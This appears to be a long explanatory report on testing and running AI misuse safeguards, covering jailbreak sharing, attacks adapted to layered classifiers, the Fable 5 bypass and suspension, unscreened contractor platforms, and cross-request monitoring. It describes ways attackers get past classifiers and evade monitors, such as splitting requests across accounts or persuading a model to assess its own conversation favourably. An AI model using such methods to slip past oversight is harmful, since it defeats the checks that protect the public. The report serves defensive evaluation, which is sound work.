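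Sharing also spreads the cost. Testers spent a combined 1,736 hours to find one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's newest system. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, that is $173,600, far more than the novice in the safety case can afford. Split between six buyers, it is about $29,000 each, just within the novice's budget.

The safety case includes a model for estimating how much this matters. Its main equation is

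$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of harmful requests an attacker gets answered, $Q$ is how many they would make per day if the model had no safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to get all $r$ past the safeguards. The functions $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ give the chance of causing the harm after a given time, without safeguards and with them, respectively. In this formula, safeguards delay the attacker's progress but don't change what the attacker eventually learns.

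Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the attacker asks for three a day, so collecting them takes 20 days. Finding ways past the safeguards adds 40 days. Ten people a year try, and anyone who gets all 60 answers has a 10% chance of success. Seven of the ten would persist for 20 days, but only two would persist for 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist | Expected successes per year |
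|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Safeguards, with each attacker working alone | 60 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards, with a working jailbreak in circulation | About 20 | 7 | About 0.7 |

The safeguards prevent most of the expected harm when attackers work alone, but almost none once a jailbreak circulates. In the model, attempts are independent and their number per year is fixed. The real effect could be worse, because a shared jailbreak helps many people at once and news of it could encourage others to try. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose assumptions cautious enough to avoid underestimating the risk.

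Wide sharing also makes a jailbreak easier for the developer to find and fix. The hypothetical developer retrains the model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A jailbreak posted publicly may therefore stop working much sooner than one shared privately among a few people.

Attackers may search for jailbreaks or buy them, so testers need the same opportunity. Clymer and colleagues would give testers internet access, other AI models and a cash budget. Without these, a test measures only how hard it is to discover a jailbreak from scratch.

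UK AISI's point about skill therefore holds for novices working alone, as long as using the attack requires expertise. That may not be long. Once someone builds a tool, others can run an attack that took experts months to develop, and AI models that write code will probably shorten the weeks of work needed to reproduce a published method. UK AISI has tried to slow this by withholding its code, its attack text and details of the algorithm.

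### Knowing the design and testing its layers

Developers can't assume for long that attackers know nothing about a safeguard. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues have published the structure of Anthropic's system, including the 0.55 and 0.45 weights that combine the two detectors' scores. Attackers can read this, so testers should have it too. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a developer who plans to describe its safeguards at launch but withholds the description from testers beforehand, so the testers would know less than the attackers they stand in for.

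Anthropic has not published the probe's weights or the production thresholds, and ordinary users can't see the model's activations, which makes these details harder for attackers to learn. This secrecy matters because probe-aware tests on open models, where researchers had full access, found much weaker protection than tests with ordinary prompts. Keeping the details private and retraining the probe support the assumption that attackers don't know them, while leaks and patient trial and error weaken it. A developer should therefore test at least once with testers who have the full design, to see how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

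Another assumption is that attackers can't work on one layer at a time. This assumption holds best when the service gives the same response whichever layer blocks a request. In *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), the success rate of attacks on an open research pipeline from 2025 rose from 0% to 71% once the researchers adapted the attacks to its layers.

This assumption is more likely to hold if developers return the same error message whichever layer blocks a request, and don't offer the same detector elsewhere as a standalone service. Averaging two detectors' scores also helps, because the user sees only their combined decision.

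Showing the same message for every block makes it harder for honest users to respond. A chemist who sees only "request declined" can't tell that a biology classifier blocked the question, and so doesn't know whether to reword it or apply for an exemption. If a model's notices explain each block, testers should see the same notices.

Developers still have good reason to test the layers separately. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) points out that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, and suggests testing components separately and combining the results. Testing this way doesn't imply that attackers have the same access. Developers also need to check the combined estimate against attacks on the whole system, as the earlier test of a seven-layer stack showed.

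### What government testers can see and do

Government testers work with far more access than ordinary users. In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists what the testers received. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, UK AISI's American counterpart. UK AISI's testers had:

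- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations
- the option to have some safeguards and penalties switched off, including account bans

Anthropic gave British and American government testers similar access. They received early versions of its classifiers, along with models whose protections ranged from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic also gave them the live classifier scores mentioned earlier and documents describing the system's design and known vulnerabilities.

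Each kind of access saves testers time. They can compare an answer with one from an unguarded model to see whether a disguise has made it worse. They can read a monitor's reasoning to learn why it flagged a request. With bans switched off, they can fail thousands of times without opening a new account. OpenAI says real attackers would have none of these advantages.

The results therefore don't measure how often ordinary users would bypass the safeguards. If experts break a prototype in six hours with access to scores and documents and no risk of being banned, that doesn't tell us how long a customer would need to break the released version, where the developer may already have fixed the faults the experts used. The test also can't show what share of customers would succeed, because the testers weren't a sample of customers.

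But the results still matter for ordinary users' safety, because a tester may need classifier scores to find a jailbreak that then works from an ordinary account. Someone without the scores could find the same weakness more slowly, or get the jailbreak from someone else. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to a universal jailbreak found by government testers, instead of just blocking that attack.

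Some faults don't depend on special access. During its collaboration with OpenAI, UK AISI found configuration errors that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering any checks. An ordinary user might have come across one by accident. The collaboration produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforced the rules and how it trained its classifiers.

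Government tests can also show how much protection a safeguard missing from the test would have provided. By the end of its work with OpenAI, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks on the full system, and developing these attacks triggered many flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably let it detect and eventually ban a malicious user who did the same. This is plausible, but the testers worked with bans disabled, so they didn't measure how long a ban would take or how easily the user could return.

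Ordinary attackers far outnumber any government team and can keep trying for months after release, so one of millions of users may stumble on an odd trick that a small expert team misses. Government results are therefore not a strict worst case, even though each tester has unusually good access.

A developer could measure how much access helps attackers by giving comparable teams the same questions but different information. Suppose teams that see classifier scores take 10 hours on average to succeed, and teams that don't take 40. Hiding the scores then makes the attack take four times as long for people with that level of skill. A single test in which attackers have every privilege can't show which privileges mattered.

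### Why a probe can't protect downloaded weights

A probe protects a hosted model because the developer controls the computer that runs it, so the user cannot skip the probe.

People who download a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run them on their own computers with their own software. The probe is a separate classifier, and the model can write answers without it. Even if the publisher includes a perfectly accurate probe with the download, the user can leave it out or ignore its score.

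The same applies to external classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute found that users of downloadable models can disable monitoring and cheaply remove trained-in refusals. The publisher can't fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded. Experts broke these models' safeguards much faster than those of well-defended hosted models, but they broke the weaker safeguards of some other hosted models about as quickly.

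Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples, can also weaken a safeguard. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights. The developer can still run a probe, but the extra training changes the activations it reads, so a probe trained on the original model may give misleading scores. The external classifier doesn't have this problem because it reads text, although fine-tuning could teach the model to write harmful answers in a form the classifier doesn't recognise.

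A bypass rate measured on the original model may not apply to a fine-tuned version. Developers can reduce the risk by checking customers' training data, limiting who may fine-tune, and retesting the probe on each new version. The UK AI Security Institute warns that fine-tuning access can introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix.

For downloadable models, protection has to be built into the weights. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* (2026) summarises an October study of downloadable protein models in which this filtering was effective and selective but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Someone who has the weights and the missing data may be able to teach the model what was removed.

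A developer that hosts its model also has to protect the weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the probe. UK AISI's principles for safeguard evaluation leave theft to separate security work, so a good result on a misuse test doesn't show that the weights are secure.

Downloadable models also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards remain useful. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two leading downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of hosted models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap continues, even a perfect safeguard on a new hosted model would keep its cyber abilities from attackers for only about four to seven months. The delay is still valuable, because defenders can use the hosted model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar help.

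### Reading a result by its assumptions

A test result is easiest to interpret when the tester reports each assumption about the attacker's access beside it. The table lists the evidence on each assumption and how it should affect a reader's interpretation.

| Assumption | Evidence | Consequence for reading a test |
|---|---|---|
| Users learn only whether the system blocked a request | UK AISI's automated attack got past two deployed classifier systems with this feedback alone | Hidden scores slow attackers down, but they don't show that the system is safe from automated search |
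| The number of attempts is limited | Bounty testers sent 198,000 queries to the probe-based system, while UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers used about 660,000 | A result of zero applies only to a similar number of attempts |
| The developer closes suspicious accounts | OpenAI expects repeated flags to lead to a ban, but UK AISI tested with bans off | Add the time needed to replace accounts, or report the result as one without bans |
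| Attackers have little skill or time | UK AISI's method took months to develop, and a company researcher needed weeks to reproduce it | The result may stop applying to novices once someone shares the tool or the jailbreak |
| Attackers don't know how the safeguard works | Anthropic has published the main design of its system | Testers need at least the published information |
| Attackers can't work on the layers separately | Success against an open research pipeline rose from 0% to 71% after adaptation | A test with unadapted attacks may greatly overstate protection |
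| Attackers can't get the weights or fine-tune the model | The UK AI Security Institute found that users can disable monitors on downloaded models | The result doesn't apply to downloaded or stolen copies, and fine-tuned versions need their own tests |

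## Keeping the safeguard working after release

A bypass rate describes one version of a safeguard during one test. After release, attackers invent new jailbreaks, the developer changes the model and the software around it, and customers send kinds of requests that nobody tested. Safeguards can also fail without an attacker, and in one of the largest failures that Anthropic has disclosed, the classifiers weren't running.

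### When the classifier never runs

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement because they found that bugs could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound. They name no specific bug, but Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a serious one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not cover the platforms where outside contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which generated around 133 million exchanges.

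The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody noticed that anything was missing. The model's own refusals were the only protection left if a contractor asked a dangerous question. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have been hired by one of the vendors that supplied the contractors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but staff didn't see any conversations that Sonnet 5 missed, and finding no misuse in a sample of 30 doesn't rule it out in up to about a tenth of the red-teaming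 group. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar faults that it didn't know about.

An end-to-end test could have caught this fault, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed because the classifier worked. For this test, the developer regularly sends requests that the safeguard should block, using every route by which people reach the model, including the app, the API, cloud partners' platforms and internal tools. The test passes only if the system blocks each request and records the block. The developer can also compare the number of exchanges the model answered with the number the probe scored. If the model answered a million exchanges in a day and the probe scored 940,000 of them, 60,000 went unscreened.

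Both checks need a complete list of routes. When Anthropic published an earlier Risk Report in February, the gap was still open and the company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A test plan based on that report would have left those platforms out.

### Retraining without breaking something else

Suppose a probe normally escalates 5.5% of traffic and one morning escalates 9%. Attackers may be more active, ordinary users may be asking about a disease outbreak in the news, or a model update may have shifted the activations that the probe reads. The developer can narrow down the cause by rescoring a fixed set of stored exchanges. If their scores have changed, the cause is in the model or the software; otherwise, the traffic has changed.

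When someone reports a bypass, the developer first has to reproduce it in the released product. A screenshot on social media doesn't confirm a bypass, because it doesn't show which safeguards were active or whether the answer was correct. The developer then has to find the part that failed, since retraining a classifier won't fix a setting that turns it off.

If the classifier did fail, the developer can write a rule covering the new attack, generate examples and retrain. Testing the classifier on variations of the attack that were kept out of the training data shows whether it has learned more than the exact wording in the report. The developer then has to set a new threshold and replay old attacks, along with harmless requests that resemble the new attack. A fix can stop an attack and still make the product worse. Anthropic's July classifier for Fable 5 stopped the reported bypass but flagged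 more routine coding requests.

Developers must repeat much of this work for each new model, including training a new probe and having people red team the complete system again. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 within three months, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces another successor.

### What a single exchange can't show

A detector that judges each exchange separately will miss an attacker who divides a project into innocent-looking pieces. Each piece may be only slightly more typical of attackers than of other users, which is far too little to justify a block. Added together, the pieces can be strong evidence. If every request is $L$ times as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent user, and the requests are independent, then

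$$\text{odds after } n \text{ requests} = \text{odds before} \times L^n$$

Suppose 20 accounts in a million belong to attackers, which makes the starting odds about 1 to 50,000, and suppose $L$ is 2.

| Requests seen | Probability that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 8 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 57% |
| 20 | 95% |

An attacker can weaken this evidence by using several accounts. If the attacker splits the 16 requests between four accounts, the probability for each account is only about 0.03%. The developer would have to link the accounts, perhaps through shared payment details or network addresses.

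The calculation underestimates how often innocent users would be flagged, because their requests aren't independent either. A virologist's twentieth question about viruses adds almost no evidence of misuse to the first nineteen, yet the formula doubles the odds each time. A monitor built this way would mostly flag specialists such as virologists. It needs evidence that separates them from attackers, such as attempts to hide who is asking or what the answers are for.

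Real operations spread their work across agents and sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, described in Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

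### Monitoring designs and what developers have measured

By March 2025, Anthropic was looking for patterns across conversations, using two methods that summarise large numbers of them so that investigators could spot misuse its standard detectors had missed (Anthropic, 2025). The investigators then banned the accounts involved.

The best recent measurements concern single conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has run since June. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. The check uses little compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and probes are attractive for the same reason.

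On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of those it considered high-priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so an attack that both missed would not lower the detection rates. An attacker who has persuaded Claude to help may also have persuaded it to assess the conversation favourably. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the check may miss harm when users deliberately try to get past its safeguards.

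A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking answers, but self-assessment only flags conversations for later review. Even so, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false flags. If there were also 100 high-priority harmful conversations and the check caught 94, they would account for fewer than one flag in 100. Reviewers therefore depend heavily on the priority score to decide what to read first.

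Zhang and colleagues say the check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. They don't say how many cases it found, but the finding shows that the live safeguards had been missing something substantial. Reviewing conversations afterwards is still limited, because the user already has the answer by then.

Anthropic has published a design for a system that monitors across requests, but apparently no results, such as how many attacks it detects or how many innocent users it flags. It opened a public beta of the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 23 November 2026 for business customers who don't want Anthropic to keep their data. The system examines patterns across many requests and creates a case file when it finds something suspicious. The file lists the type of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s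 Claude Misuse Beta*). The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

A developer could test the monitor by having red-teamers carry out harmless imitations of long attacks, spread across sessions and accounts, while also running it on the accounts of specialists who have agreed to take part. The developer would then measure the share of imitation attacks detected, how far each had progressed when it was detected, and the share of specialists flagged each month. The last figure matters because even a low monthly error rate adds up. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5% of biologists each month, independently, about 6% of them would be flagged at least once within a year.

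### Keeping the data

A monitor can't connect today's request with last month's unless some record of the earlier one still exists. Anthropic's 30-day storage of Fable 5 traffic gives investigators time to follow a lead, but an attacker who asks one question every five weeks never has more than one in storage. Keeping data longer would help catch that attacker, but it would also mean storing more of everyone else's medical questions, company secrets and private conversations, which a thief or a court order could expose.

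Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reduces this drawback by leaving the data with customers. They pay for their own cloud storage, where they keep the conversations encrypted with their own keys. On the provider's side, only automated systems may examine the content. Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read it, and that Anthropic doesn't use it to train models or classifiers.

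These protections make investigation harder. Anthropic receives information about a flagged case but can't read the conversation, so it relies on the customer to judge what happened. This works when an employee or software agent at a bank misuses the model, but much less well if the customer is the attacker, because the suspect would then be reviewing the evidence. The conversations also can't be used as training data, so finding a new kind of attack at one company does less to improve the classifiers that protect the others.

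### Closing accounts and closing the wrong ones

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations the company had disrupted since December 2025. Five of the cases involved activity that could have supported biological weapons development. The users were working scientists. Anthropic banned them but said it could not assert that they had intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

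Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the researchers also got around geographic restrictions and took steps to obscure the purpose of their work. One used an automatically generated account from an unsupported region. Such evasion is better evidence of misuse than a run of blocked questions, because most vaccine researchers have no reason to disguise what they are doing. It isn't proof, since someone in an unsupported country might hide their location just to use the product.

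Anthropic may have cut off legitimate research, but if the scientists' work wasn't legitimate, waiting for proof of intent could have been disastrous. Anthropic publishes the number of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals in its Transparency Hub. The number of successful appeals is a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans, since some innocent users never appeal.

Wrongly closing an account harms a user far more than blocking one answer, because they may lose their files, saved work and access at a critical moment. Linking accounts can spread the harm to other users. If a university's researchers share a network address, one person's suspicious activity could cut off the whole laboratory. A developer can limit the damage by first restricting only the sensitive subject, having a person review the evidence before closing the account, and letting the user appeal to someone who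 did not make the original decision.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a developer and a government had to judge a reported bypass quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, describing it in the launch post as a model it had made safe for general use. According to Bansal, bounty testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

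The US government then learned of a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In their tests, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

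The government's full reasoning is not public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not disclosed the order, which Anthropic said cited national security authorities. The concern is understandable, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users, and someone had bypassed them. Three days after launch, officials may not have been able to tell whether the weakness was small.

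Anthropic argued that the bypass had only let through the kind of probably harmless requests that Fable 5's classifiers block as a precaution, and had exposed no ability unique to a Mythos-class model. The company tested less capable models and found that many, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the downloadable Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

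This is strong evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what else their method could have obtained. To find out, testers would have to use the same method on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, but its post gives no results from such a test. Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the bypass was minor at most and called the American response outsized, but it admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

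The directive also fit the problem poorly because it sorted users by nationality. An American attacker who knew the method would have been as dangerous as a foreign one, and a German hospital using Fable 5 to fix its software posed no more risk than an American hospital.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Cyber Security News's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that government testers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but it gives no figures from those tests.

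### Grading a bypass

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a shared severity scale, and began drafting one for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor adds up scores on four criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score | Evidence from the Fable 5 case |
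|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up experts | Weaker models reproduced the reported results |
| Breadth | The method works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several vulnerabilities, but only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Anthropic's post gives no success rate per attempt |
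| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work or stays confidential | Anyone can find it online | Press accounts later described the method |

A bypass with zero capability gain is scored CJS-0, regardless of the other criteria. The Fable 5 bypass probably belongs there, based on Anthropic's account of the evidence. This rule makes sense for a method that can only reveal what any search engine would, but it is risky for a new method that works easily and widely and has so far been tried only on simple tasks. An assessor should look for harder tasks that the method can unlock before scoring it CJS-0.

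The draft partly allows for such mistakes. The calculated level is a minimum, which an assessor can raise if, for example, a fix will take a long time or the bypass is more dangerous when combined with another. But the developer has an interest in a low grade, so an outside assessor should be able to check the evidence.

Grades also change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that reveals it today adds nothing because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. Conversely, a bypass that one trusted researcher has kept confidential becomes more urgent when someone posts it online, even though the model hasn't changed.

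The grade determines how fast the developer responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to disrupt a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It has opened a programme on HackerOne for reports about Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### What "over 99%" measures

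The 99% figure measures only how often the new classifier stops the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 attempts without a failure to claim a block rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, and the claim would cover only attempts like those.

Even if only 1% of attempts got through, a persistent attacker would probably succeed eventually. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker, which matters more here than the exact percentage. Account monitoring could also detect the many failed attempts.

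The figure provides almost no information about other techniques. Suppose attackers use 20 techniques equally often and each works 30% of the time. If the developer cuts one technique's success rate to 1%, the overall bypass rate falls from 30% to about 28.6%, and it returns to 30% if the people who used that technique switch to the other 19. To find out whether the new classifier had improved Fable 5's general resistance, Anthropic would need to have fresh attackers try both the old and new systems and compare their success rates.

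### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Many security professionals need the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers block. For example, a company may hire people to break into its own network and report how they did it. Their requests look much like a criminal's, and the difference is who is asking and whether the network's owner has agreed.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits. They also block a large fraction of lower-risk work as a safety margin, but are meant to allow benign work such as debugging. Anthropic expects to keep blocking the high-risk professional work until it has better controls for giving access only to "known good actors".

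Anthropic, for example, applies fewer safeguards to Mythos 5 for the few selected partners in Project Glasswing because it has decided to trust their organisations. A classifier is much less useful for this group, since nearly every request that resembles an attack is part of someone's job. Protection comes instead from identity checks, limits on what each user may do, secure accounts and close monitoring. A developer could also keep blocking the prohibited group of requests for vetted users, because a professional testing a bank's defences rarely needs working ransomware.

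Vetting can fail in ways that a classifier test doesn't cover. The Next Web article describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without any classifiers blocking biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the route had been open for several weeks.
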